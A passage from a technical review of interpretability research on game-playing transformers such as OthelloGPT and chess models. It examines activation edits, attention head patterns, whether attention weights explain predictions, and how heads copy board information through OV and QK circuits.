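The studies in the table edited several layers, since an edit to only one can fail. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped C4 after layer 4, and layer 5 restored the original colour. The new colour persisted only when they repeated the edit in later layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that the predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. This is probably because the edits affect only the last position, so attention heads in later layers can still copy information from earlier positions, where the board is unchanged.

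Hazineh and colleagues took a game with two possible next moves, A and B, and ran the network on the game with B played. They then edited the activations of one layer at a time to match the board after A, and measured how closely the output came to resemble the output for A. Averaged over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits after layers 6 and 7 had no effect, although the probe is about as accurate there as anywhere.

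The failure after layer 7 is expected, because only the final matrix follows, and it can add up evidence from single squares but cannot check whether an empty square, a "theirs" and a "mine" lie in a row. The failure after layer 6 is more informative, because layer 7 still follows. Either the network has largely determined its moves by then, or layer 7 gets its information in some other way.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. Even one with a single layer and a single head chose legal moves about 95% of the time. In one-layer networks, the probe was about as accurate as it is after layer 0 of the full network, but edits did not change the predictions as expected. Hazineh and colleagues concluded that shallow networks represent the board in a form a probe can read but do not use it. The experiment does not establish this, because the edit changes the layer's output, which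 only the final matrix then processes. The network could have used the colours earlier, between the layer's attention heads and its MLP. A network with four layers of one head each responded to edits much like the full network.

Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network may rely only on "surface statistics" for late positions, because fewer continuations remain. Nanda and colleagues' edits after move 30 are evidence against this, since they left only 0.11 errors. The two experiments differ in how many layers they edit. Attention heads could also restore the original board from earlier positions, which are more numerous late in a game, so an edit to a single layer may fail even if the network uses the board.

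### Edits in chess models

Linear probes also found the board in a network that Karvonen (2024) trained to predict the next character in transcripts of human chess games. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online games, with separate tokens for the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. Their probes assigned each square one of 13 labels, covering six kinds of piece in two colours and empty squares. Accuracy peaked at 95% in the middle layers, but it was already 78% before layer 0, presumably because many pieces are still on their starting squares. The network's own computation therefore accounts for much less of the score than 95% suggests.

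The chess network also produced similar activations when different move sequences led to the same board. The average cosine similarity between these activations (1 for vectors that point the same way) exceeded that of random pairs by 0.04 before layer 0 and by 0.70 after the last layer. But transcripts that lead to the same board also tend to share moves and have similar lengths, and a comparison with random pairs does not separate these effects from the effect of the board.

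Davis and colleagues picked the piece the network was most likely to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square. After the edit, the total probability of all tokens that would be legal without the piece averaged 88.8%. Edits reached about 41% with directions derived from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features.

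Davis and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they are average probabilities. Even without an edit, the network assigns 41.0% to moves that remain legal once the piece is gone. From that baseline, the linear edits close about four fifths of the gap to the network's normal 99.7%, and the sparse autoencoder edits close almost none of it. The effect depends on the edit's direction, since a random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the linear edit.

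This test is easier to pass than the one in Othello. An edit that only stopped the network from naming one square would also shift probability to legal moves, without changing the rest of the board. One example in the paper gives stronger evidence. After White's pawn goes to e4 and Black's to d5, the network gives a 75.8% probability to capturing the black pawn. Davis and colleagues edited the network's representation of the black pawns so that one stood on e5, directly in front of White's, and none on d5. The white pawn then had no legal move, and the probability of moving it fell almost to zero, even though the edit had not changed the white pawn. One would expect this indirect effect if the network uses the board, but it is a single case.

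### A placebo for edits

A random vector is a weak control because it rarely points towards anything the network uses. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 study, used a stricter control on a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. This network receives the board itself as input, so the study examines pins, a concept derived from the board. A pinned piece cannot move because it shields its king from attack. A linear probe detected pins well above several baselines, and shifting the activations along the pin direction changed the network's evaluation of its moves.

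The placebo was a direction for a broader fact, that a king and an enemy bishop, rook or queen stand on the same line. It was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction but had a larger effect at the same strength. The edits rarely changed the network's recommended move. So an edit can have a larger effect than random vectors and still not show that the network uses the concept the probe is named for.

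The Othello edits are less open to this objection. Each edit implies a new set of legal moves, and the network gets the entire set right in the great majority of cases. A direction for some related fact could produce the same set only by accident. A placebo would be more useful for the "flipped" direction, where Nanda and colleagues' edits left an average of 0.49 errors. That direction probably overlaps with the one for "theirs", since discs that have just flipped are nearly always "theirs".

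### Correct moves before a correct board

If the network always derived its moves from the board, the board should be correct no later than the layer where the moves are correct. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the final matrix to each layer's residual stream, as if the network ended there, and found the first layer at which the N highest-scoring moves were exactly the N legal ones. As mentioned earlier, from about move 30 onwards the legal moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board.

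Part of the explanation could be that the test for the board is much harder. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe that is right on 99.5% of squares would get at least one square wrong on 27% of boards. The test for moves gets easier as the board fills up. There are 125,970 possible answers with 20 empty squares and eight legal moves, but only 20 with six empty squares and three legal moves.

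Nanda and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement for the board. In one version, 90% of the squares had to be right, and in another, only the squares that make the legal moves possible. The moves still came first in some endgames, so the strict criterion cannot fully explain that order. However, neither version makes the test for moves harder.

They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. The network could, for example, combine whether a square is empty with whether it lies on the edge or has "mine" discs around it. Yet their edits after move 30 show that the board still influences the final prediction. The network may have separate circuits for the cues and the board, or its early layers may make a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board. The second possibility would explain both why correct moves can appear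 early and why edits still work.

The probes also become less accurate towards the end of the game. This could be a consequence of the simpler cues, if they make an exact board less necessary. But the network might equally have learned the cues because it could not finish the board in time. Comparing layers in a finished network cannot settle which came first. (The training signal may also be weaker for some squares than for others, a question about learning that these experiments do not address.)

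### The last layer without most of its input

In another surprising result from the bachelor's thesis mentioned earlier, the student removed from the input to layer 7's MLP everything that layers 1 to 6 had written, leaving only the residual stream after layer 0 and the output of layer 7's own heads. Over 1,024 games, the share of illegal top choices rose from 0.007% to 0.061%.

That is nearly nine times as many errors, but still only about 37 in about 60,000 predictions. The F1 score for the full set of legal moves, a stricter measure, fell more noticeably, from 0.993 to 0.961. Even so, the last MLP can evidently perform most of its function without direct access to the board that probes find at the same token position.

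This does not make layers 1 to 6 unnecessary, because layer 7's heads still read the complete residual stream after layer 6 and can pass on what those layers computed. When the student removed middle or early layers at some positions instead, the network no longer performed nearly as well.

The result fits Hazineh and colleagues' finding that editing the board after layer 6 has no effect. If the last MLP relies mainly on the heads' output, changing the board in the stream that bypasses them should have little effect. But the heads can attend to the current position as well as earlier ones, and they could be copying colours, partly computed legal moves or both. To find out, one would have to block the heads from attending to the current position but not the earlier ones, and then do the reverse.

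## Which moves the attention heads look at

Plotting attention patterns is the simplest way to see where any head, including those in layer 7, could get its information. Hazineh and colleagues plotted all 64 heads of their separately trained copy of OthelloGPT. Most of the patterns have stripes because the heads attend to every second move.

They sorted the heads into four types. Mine-heads attend to moves by the player about to move, and theirs-heads attend to moves by the opponent. First-move heads attend only to the opening move, and last-move heads attend to the latest move or the one before it. The table shows the percentage of heads of each type in each layer. Each layer has eight heads, so one head is 12.5%.

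| Layer | Mine | Theirs | First move | Last moves | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 62.3 | 25.0 | 0 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 0 | 49.5 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |

Mine-heads and theirs-heads together make up 85% of the heads in layers 0 to 5 but only 24% in layers 6 and 7. In Hazineh and colleagues' data, every head in layers 2 and 3 is one of these two types, but three heads in layer 0 and two in layer 1 fit none of the four types. This contradicts their statement that the first four layers contain only mine-heads and theirs-heads. First-move heads appear only in the last two layers, and last-move heads only in layers 4 and 7.

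The first-move heads may contribute little. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with no useful information to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, and the opening move is always available. This is a guess that the attention pattern alone can't confirm.

The last-move type also includes both heads that attend to the current position and heads that attend to the previous one, so the classification can't show which kind lets layer 7's MLP work without most of its direct input.

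Nanda and colleagues independently found the same stripes in the original network. In layer 0, they list two heads that attend only to "my" moves and three that attend only to "your" moves. The network in the table has three mine-heads and two theirs-heads in that layer, so separate training runs seem to produce the same types of head, though not the same number of each. Hazineh and colleagues found both types even in a network with a single layer.

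### Why every second move

The token C4 is the same whichever player puts a disc there. A head that gave equal weight to all earlier moves could therefore gather information about which squares are occupied, but not about who played there. Because the players alternate, the distance back to a move determines who made it. The latest move and every second one before it are the opponent's, and the rest belong to the player about to move.

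The opening D3, C3, C4, E3 shows which moves each type of head would select:

| Position | Latest move | To move | A mine-head attends to | A theirs-head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D3 | White | (no move available) | D3 |
| 2 | C3 | Black | D3 | C3 |
| 3 | C4 | White | C3 | D3, C4 |
| 4 | E3 | Black | D3, C4 | C3, E3 |

D3 changes columns with every turn, as mine/theirs coding requires. A mine-head can therefore treat every move it selects in the same way, without information about whether Black or White is about to move. (At position 1 it has to attend to D3 anyway, because there is no other move.) A forfeited turn breaks the alternation, and from then on the count gives the wrong player for every move before the forfeit.

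Sorting moves by player gives only the board without flips, which Garg found predicts the colours of discs poorly. At position 4, for instance, the mine-head still selects D3, although White's E3 has just flipped that disc. The stripes therefore explain how the network could compute the board without flips, but not how it then corrects the colours of flipped discs.

### How far back the heads look

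In a plot of one sample game, Hazineh and colleagues also noticed that mine-heads and theirs-heads attend to moves throughout the game in early layers, but only to the most recent moves in later layers.

If the network combined blocks of moves, we would expect the opposite, with distances doubling from layer to layer. The stripes don't fit that method well either. Heads that looked back exactly 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 moves would be theirs-heads, because those distances are all even, but seven of the eight heads in layer 3 are mine-heads. The network could still combine blocks in a less regular way, but the attention patterns provide no evidence that it does.

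The broad attention patterns in early layers fit local rules that draw on many earlier moves. The shorter reach of later layers fits the method that starts from an approximate board and improves it, because a mine-head with a short reach attends mostly to the position just before the current one. But that method would produce a short reach in every layer, so the patterns best fit a mixture in which early layers gather moves from the whole game and later layers rely more on recent positions.

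### How little the patterns change between games

In the bachelor's thesis on OthelloGPT, the attention weights had an average variance of 0.0007 across 200 games, and the student describes the attention patterns as almost constant from game to game.

A variance of 0.0007 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.026. This is not obviously small, because each row of a pattern sums to 1, so the average weight over 59 positions is only 0.033. But the variance is small compared with that of a head that looks something up by putting all its weight on a single earlier move that differs from game to game. If every earlier move were equally likely, that head's variance would be about 0.03, more than forty times the measured value.

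So most heads are much closer to a fixed pattern than to a lookup. But the figure is an average over all 64 heads, so there could be exceptions. A single lookup head would add about 0.0005 to the average, most of the measured 0.0007.

Judging by the table of head types, exceptions might be in layers 6 and 7. In layers 0 to 5, nearly all the shares are close to multiples of 12.5%, as they would be if each head had the same type in every game. Many of the shares in layers 6 and 7 are not. First-move heads make up 28.8% of layer 6, or 2.3 of its 8 heads, which suggests that some heads there change type from game to game or from position to position.

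If a head's attention pattern is fixed, the pattern contains no information about the board in a particular game. The head gives moves 1, 2 and 3 the same weights whatever those moves were, so its output differs between games only because the information it copies differs.

This makes one version of the last-flip method unlikely, at least for most heads. After D3, C3, the last move to flip D4 was move 2. After D3, E3, it was move 1, because E3 flips only E4. To find the last flip of D4, a head would have to attend to different positions in these two games, which a fixed pattern cannot do. Weights that fall with distance could still favour recent flips in any game, and the student found that heads typically attend less to earlier moves.

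### Heads in a chess network

Davis and Sukthankar, in *Decoding Chess Mastery*, classified the heads of a chess network in a similar way. The network has 12 layers of 12 heads, and Toshniwal and colleagues had trained it on transcripts of human games. Each move is two tokens, the square the piece leaves and the square it goes to. Davis and Sukthankar ran the network on the first ten moves of 1,000 games and averaged each head's attention pattern over the games.

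Four patterns are common among the heads. Twenty heads attend to complete moves by one player, either the one whose turn it is or the opponent, so they are the counterparts of mine-heads and theirs-heads. Seven attend only to one kind of token, either the squares pieces left or the squares they went to. Another seven are selective only at certain points. One of these, for example, attends to White's earlier destination squares when the network has to predict White's next one, and otherwise spreads its weight about equally. Three more attend to earlier tokens of the kind the network has to predict next.

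That makes 37 of 144 heads, or 26%. Only 14% sort moves by player, compared with about 70% in the Othello network. Sorting moves by player may matter less in chess, because pieces never change colour and the square a piece leaves already provides much information about who moved. Unlike an Othello network, a chess network also has to distinguish two kinds of token.

As in Othello, the heads with regular patterns are mostly in the earlier layers. Layers 0 to 6 contain 32 of the 37, and the last two layers contain none. Three heads in the last layer have diffuse average patterns, which Davis and Sukthankar take as a sign that these heads depend strongly on the state of the game. But a head that spread its weight evenly in every game would have the same average pattern as one that attended to a different move each time. Telling them apart would require the variance between games, as in the thesis.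 Ten opening moves are also a narrow sample, since human games are most alike at the start.

*RePAIR* (2026) describes a different kind of chess model, which fills in missing positions of a game from the positions around them, and cautiously suggests that some of its heads may show a similar alternation by attending to one player. These heads also attended to boards further away than the nearest known one, although those boards contained only redundant information. Another version of the model, with attention restricted to the relevant boards, performed no better, so the attention weight on a board is evidently a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

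### Whether attention weights explain predictions

Language researchers have argued about this problem since 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common practice of explaining a model's prediction by highlighting the words with the most attention. The models were mostly recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the results with one attention layer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

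Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of importance averaged only 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. In one negative review, the model attended mostly to the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasized "was" and produced almost the same prediction. Randomly shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as medical records in which a few words indicated diabetes.

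Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, while a real model has to compute the weights for every text with the same parameters. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

They proposed several tests, starting with whether the task needs attention. On two collections of news texts, models with equal weights on every word did almost as well as models with learned weights (an F1 score of 0.960 compared with 0.964 on one of them), so such tasks cannot show much about attention. They also trained complete models to give the same predictions as the original models but with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found.

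Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processed words in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the model trained to differ. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter. But on one of the four datasets, the weights from the model trained to differ did just as well.

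Whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one wants from an explanation. Attention can provide a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, without providing a faithful one, which accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of this debate assumes the narrow goal of ranking input words by importance, and that other methods exist for that purpose. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that establishing a mechanism requires intervening on the heads, not just plotting their attention.

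Jain and Wallace's explanation for their results also applies to OthelloGPT, although the 2019 experiments used different architectures and mostly a different kind of task, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) also notes. They suspected that each hidden state already contained information about the surrounding words, so the weight on a word's position did not measure the weight on the word itself. In their simplest models, which did not mix words before the attention layer, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65.

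In OthelloGPT, the same mixing begins after layer 0. A layer 0 head that attends to position 20 reads only the twentieth move and its place in the game. In layer 3, the residual stream at position 20 also contains what earlier heads copied from moves 1 to 19. A later head that attends only to recent moves can therefore pick up information about the opening, and a plot of its attention pattern would not show this.

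A related test to the one with equal weights would be to replace each head's pattern with its average over many games and count how often the network still plays legal moves. If it did nearly as well, the small differences between games would hardly matter, and a particular prediction would have to be explained by what the heads copy and what the MLPs do with it. If it played far fewer legal moves, some of those differences would be important even though the average variance is only 0.0007.

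Different interventions on the same heads can also point to different conclusions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that patching the attention of certain heads in a chess engine's network had visible effects in some sets of puzzles, but ablating these heads suggested that their contribution was more subtle or indirect.

### Causal graphs from attention weights

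*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) takes a much more optimistic view of attention. It derives a graph from the attention weights in which an arrow from one move to another means that the first is a cause of the second. In Othello, for example, White can play C3 after Black's opening move D3 only because D3 turned D4 black, so the graph should have an arrow from D3 to C3. White can also play C5, but that move outflanks D5, which was black from the start, so there should be no arrow from D3 to C5.

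The derivation starts from a standard model of cause and effect, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus some independent noise. With the variables in a vector $X$, the noise in $U$ and the strengths of the direct effects in a matrix $G$, this is

$$X = GX + U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad X=(I-G)^{-1}U$$

The matrix $(I-G)^{-1}$ contains total effects, including those that pass through other variables. If the variables are ordered by time, its entries are zero above the diagonal and one on it.

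An attention head computes something of the same form. Its output is $Z=AV$, where $A$ is the attention pattern and $V$ contains the values. The pattern also has only zeros above the diagonal, since later moves are invisible. Rohekar and colleagues divide each row by its diagonal entry, the weight a position gives to itself, which turns the diagonal into ones. They then treat the result as the matrix of total effects:

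$$D^{-1}A=(I-G)^{-1}$$

Here $D$ contains the diagonal entries of $A$. On this reading, the values are the noise and the head's outputs are the variables.

A made-up example with three moves shows how this method can separate direct from indirect effects. Suppose the second position gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 to the first two moves, and the third gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 to all three. Dividing each row by its last weight gives (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first move then has a total effect of 1 on the second and 0.5 on the third, and the second has an effect of 0.5 on the third. The first move's indirect effect on the third, through the second, is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. This equals its total effect, which leaves no direct effect, so the graph has no arrow from the first move to the third even though the third position gives both earlier moves the same weight.

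In practice, Rohekar and colleagues do not read $G$ off directly, because the graph may have hidden causes. They go through these steps for each head in the last layer:

1. They compute a covariance matrix, $C=(D^{-1}A)(D^{-1}A)^{\top}$, and convert it to correlations.
2. They build the graph one move at a time, connecting each new move to all the earlier ones.
3. For each connection, they test whether the two moves are still correlated once certain other moves are held fixed, and delete the connection if they are not.
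4. They work out the direction of the remaining connections as far as possible, using the fact that later moves cannot cause earlier ones.

Dividing the rows by their diagonal entries doesn't change the correlations, so the correlation between two moves equals the cosine similarity between their rows of attention weights. Two moves are correlated if their positions attend to the same earlier positions in similar proportions. In the invented pattern, the first and third moves have a correlation of 0.41, which falls to zero when the second move is held fixed.

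For each graph, Rohekar and colleagues also compute a confidence score from the p-values of the tests. When two moves really are independent, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and when they are not, p-values should cluster near 0. The score is therefore the entropy (a measure of spread) of the p-values that indicate independence, minus the entropy of those that indicate dependence:

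$$R=H_{\text{ind}}-H_{\text{dep}}$$

### Confidence and legal moves

The Othello network in these experiments was Li and colleagues' other model, trained on about 132,000 real games. The chess network was the one whose heads Davis and Sukthankar classified. Rohekar and colleagues tested both on random legal games, which differ a good deal from games people play to win. The Othello network chose a legal move 95% of the time on average, but only 88% after 15 moves, so there were enough mistakes to study.

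In both games, the networks played legal moves more often when the confidence score was higher. For Othello, the average score was higher before legal moves than before illegal ones at every game length tested, and the difference was statistically significant for games of 15 to 22 moves. The results for different lengths are not independent, because they come from the same 1,000 games cut off at different points. When the score used only plain correlations, without holding other moves fixed, the difference was significant at just one length. Holding other moves fixed therefore reveals information in the weights that plain correlations miss.

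Rohekar and colleagues also removed heads from the last layer, starting either with those that scored lowest in a given game or with those that scored highest. Removing the low-scoring heads first did less damage to legal play. So high-scoring heads matter more for the prediction, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

None of this establishes that the arrows are right, because the larger experiments measure only the method's confidence in a graph. The paper shows the graph matching the real dependencies between moves in just one example, the first four moves of an Othello opening. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that some random games look more like the training games than others, and on those the network might both have more orderly attention patterns and make fewer mistakes. To rule this out for the ablation, one could remove heads according to a simpler measure,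 such as how concentrated their weights are, and see whether the confidence score does better.

The derivation also assumes that the values at different positions are independent noise. This is doubtful, because by the last layer each position's residual stream contains information about the earlier moves, including a board that depends on all of them. If layer 2 has already carried information from D3 to a later position, the attention pattern in layer 7 may not show it. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that one move did not affect another.

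### Different graphs from nearly fixed patterns

These results seem to conflict with the thesis. The graph depends only on the attention pattern, not on the values. If a head had the same pattern in every game, its graph and confidence score would also be the same in every game, so the score could not predict anything.

However, the thesis averages its figure over all eight layers of OthelloGPT, which learned from random games, while Rohekar and colleagues used only the last layer of the network trained on real games. In the table of head types, patterns are least regular in the last two layers. Davis and Sukthankar also found no regular patterns in the last two layers of the chess network. Rohekar and colleagues' method may therefore draw on the heads that vary most.

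The training games could matter as well. Only the rules constrain the moves in a random game, but players in a real game also respond to threats and follow known openings, so attending to particular earlier moves may help a network. Small differences may also be enough, because the method converts continuous weights into connections that are either present or absent, and a slight change can push a test across the threshold.

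Measuring the variance separately for each layer of both Othello networks would show which of these explanations is right. Researchers could also check each graph by comparing it with the real dependencies in its own game and in another game of the same length. If it matched both equally well, it would reflect only move numbers.

Repeating the main experiment on OthelloGPT itself would be harder because the model makes so few mistakes that 1,000 complete games would contain only a few illegal moves to compare with the legal ones.

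### Pieces that matter but attract little attention

In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) used chess puzzles to compare attention with the effect of removing pieces. They fine-tuned an image model to mark the best move with coloured squares on a picture of a chessboard, and a video model to draw the moves that follow. They then selected puzzles in which the player can win an enemy piece, and others in which the player can attack the enemy king.

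Removing the piece that could be won lowered the strength of the image model's chosen move by 0.67, while removing another enemy piece lowered it by 0.05. The model's choice clearly depended on the right piece, but its attention hardly reflected this. The piece that could be won received 1.15 times as much attention as expected by chance, and other enemy pieces received 1.05 times as much. This small difference wasn't a sign of chess knowledge, because the model had shown the same contrast before fine-tuning. Attention to the area around the enemy king didn't depend on the kind of puzzle.

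The video model's attention was more informative. The piece that could be won received 1.13 times the attention expected by chance, and other enemy pieces received 0.86 times. The area around the king received more attention in puzzles about attacking the king, a difference that was absent before fine-tuning. Removing pieces had nearly the same effect as in the image model (0.61 and 0.02). The two models thus depended on the same pieces to a similar degree, but only the video model's attention maps showed this dependence.

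These models receive the whole board as input instead of reconstructing it from a list of moves, so the result does not transfer directly to OthelloGPT. But the image model clearly shows that a network's decision can depend heavily on something its attention maps barely highlight. Razlighi and colleagues could recognise this only because they also removed the pieces and compared the maps with those of the model before fine-tuning.

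## What the attention heads copy from earlier moves

Most heads in OthelloGPT attend to nearly the same move numbers in every game, so what they contribute to a particular board must come from what they copy. A head at move 20 that always attends to moves 19, 17 and 15 passes on different information in different games, because the residual streams at those positions differ. Researchers find out what a head passes on by reading its weight matrices or tracing its output back to its inputs. Both approaches rely on splitting the head into two parts, as Elhage and colleagues proposed.

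### Two circuits in one head

Merging the matrix that produces a head's values with the matrix that turns their weighted average back into 512 numbers gives

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j,\qquad W_{OV}=W_OW_V$$

At position $i$, an attention head adds $h_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. The weight is a single number that determines only how much the head copies from each position. The matrix $W_{OV}$, or OV circuit, determines what information it copies, and is the same for every position and every game. In OthelloGPT a value has only 64 numbers, so a head can pass on at most 64 independent quantities, all of which would be needed for the colours of all 64 squares.

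The attention score, which softmax later turns into a weight, has a similar form (leaving out the division by 8):

$$s_{ij}=x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

This product is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of $x_i$ and $x_j$ when the other is fixed. If both residual streams are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features, one from each stream.

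An invented example shows how such a product can create stripes. Suppose the residual stream contains a number $p$ that is +1 at odd positions and −1 at even ones, and that the QK circuit computes the score $-3p_ip_j$. The score is then 3 for two moves by different players and −3 for two moves by the same player. At position 5, the head would give moves 2 and 4 a weight of about 0.498 each, and moves 1, 3 and 5 about 0.001 each. White made moves 2 and 4 and is about to move again, so this is a mine-head.

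The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so the OV equation also splits a head's output into one contribution from each component. This requires holding the attention weights fixed and making a small approximation. The network rescales the residual stream before it enters each head, but researchers treat the scaling factor as a constant.

If an attention pattern were constant, the head would be a linear function of the residual streams it reads, apart from that rescaling. It could add up evidence about a square from many earlier moves, but it could not detect that three discs form a line in which the middle one flips, because this requires combining facts nonlinearly. The MLPs would have to do that.

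### Copying which squares are occupied

The easiest fact to copy is that a square is occupied, because it stays true for the rest of the game. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's embedding by the OV matrices of the layer 0 heads and compared the result with the probe's "empty" direction for the square played. If the heads copy the information that a square has been played, the two vectors should point in opposite directions. Their cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, where −1 means exactly opposite. This calculation uses only the network's weights and the probe.

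They also took 4,569 partial games, replaced one move with another legal one, and measured how each head's output changed the probe's probability that the square was empty. Which heads responded depended on which player had made the move, as one would expect if mine-heads and theirs-heads each cover half of the moves.

A research note, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, traces how layer 0 detects that a square is occupied. In the game it examines, a player fills a certain square at move 30. The evidence that the square is occupied comes mainly from head 2 at move 31 and from head 3 at move 32. The note plots the attention weights and the copied values separately. Head 2 attends mainly to the previous move and head 3 to the one before that. In all eight heads, the copied values spike at move 30 and are small elsewhere, so for this purpose the heads differ much more in where they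 attend than in what they copy. The author checked the one-move and two-move cases by hand in other games but only conjectures that the same mechanism covers older moves.

The note also finds that heads 0, 2 and 7 look back an odd number of moves. They therefore attend to moves by the player about to move, which makes them mine-heads. Nanda and colleagues, who seem to count heads from 1, list the same three as attending to "your" moves, apparently because they named them from the viewpoint of the player who had just moved. If so, the original network has three mine-heads and two theirs-heads in layer 0, not the reverse.

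The other three heads in layer 0 also copy useful information. A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, examines a neuron that fires when a player has just filled a particular square while a neighbouring square is still empty. If the neighbouring square is already occupied, heads 1, 4 and 5 send the neuron a strong negative signal from the position of the move that filled that square. The attention patterns of these heads are fairly constant, so here too the difference in signal comes from the values they copy.

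### Copying colours and changing their labels

A disc's colour is harder to copy because it can change, and even an unchanged disc switches between "mine" and "theirs" every turn. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traces how a smaller Othello network deals with this. The network has 6 layers, a width of 128 and about 1.2 million parameters, and still reaches 99.5% accuracy.

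They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. They then used the OV equation to split the activation of any attention feature by head, position and contributing lower-level feature. Many features in layer 0 represent the current move, and many in the middle layers represent the colours of squares. In layer 5, the attention output has many features for empty squares, and the MLP output has many for legal moves.

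In their worked example, White has just played B5 at move 8. White had played D3 at move 6 and Black had played C4 at move 7, so B5 outflanks C4 and turns it white. (The square names and labels here follow the earlier examples. The paper's diagram numbers the squares from 0, and the paper calls a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player who has just moved.)

He and colleagues picked the most active feature in layer 2's attention output at move 8. It represents the colours of six squares, and its three largest contributions come from three different positions:

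| Squares | Colour | Copied from | Label there | Label at move 8 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | white | move 6 | theirs | theirs | 5 |
| C3, D4, E5 | black | move 7 | theirs | mine | 2 |
| C4, D5 | white | move 8 | theirs | theirs | 5 |

Black is about to move after both move 6 and move 8, so head 5 can copy the label of D3 unchanged. After move 7, White is about to move and the black discs count as "theirs", so head 2 has to change "theirs" to "mine". The head listed in each row supplies 105% to 113% of the layer's contribution because the other heads subtract a little.

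This is a second reason for attention heads to separate the players' moves. If a direction is positive when a square is "mine" and negative when it is "theirs", the OV matrix of a head that looks back an even number of moves should preserve the direction's sign, and the OV matrix of a head that looks back an odd number should reverse it. Each head has only one OV matrix, so a head that attended to both players' moves would mix correct labels with reversed ones.

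Heads 6 and 7 in layer 0 copy information about the discs from moves 6, 7 and 8 into the residual stream at move 8, and the MLP in layer 1 combines it. By layer 2, the residual stream there contains the information that C4 has turned white.

### How a head selects one player's moves

He and colleagues also used the QK product to explain an attention pattern. They chose another mine-head, in layer 1, which attends to moves by the opponent of whoever has just moved. They took a high attention score between a black move and the white move before it and split it into contributions from pairs of features.

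The most important features at the earlier position marked the move as White's, and those at the current position marked the move as Black's. At both positions, these features included the learned vector for the position in the sequence and features from layer 0. The head therefore selects moves much as in the invented example, by who made them, regardless of the squares played. As long as nobody forfeits a turn, the move number alone determines who moved. These features could then have the same values in every game, which would explain why the attention patterns vary so little.

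However, this explains only individual scores, and a move's attention weight also depends on the scores of the other moves. If three moves score 2, 0 and 1, the first has a weight of 0.67. Adding a fourth move that scores 4 lowers the first move's weight to 0.11, although its score is still 2. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not explain how moves affect each other's weights.

Later work has developed the approach for language models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and connects them to larger graphs of how a model reaches its output. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds small sets of directions that control attention in two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but it also attributes the scores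 before softmax rather than the resulting attention weights. Comparing each score with the average of the others would be a first step toward explaining the weights, since a move with more than an equal share of attention must have an above-average score.

The account of the OV circuit is also incomplete. The three contributions in the table make up only a small part of the feature's activation. He and colleagues found that most of the remaining contributors had the same or a similar meaning, so the network seems to store each fact many times. About three quarters of the autoencoders' features were never active, which He and colleagues consider a flaw in their training. They also limit their claims to the games they examined.

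He and colleagues suspect that attention heads reading from earlier moves may inevitably copy colours that are out of date. More recent information usually outweighs the old colours, but they suggest that it sometimes doesn't, and that the network then makes a mistake.

### Averaging a square's colour over recent moves

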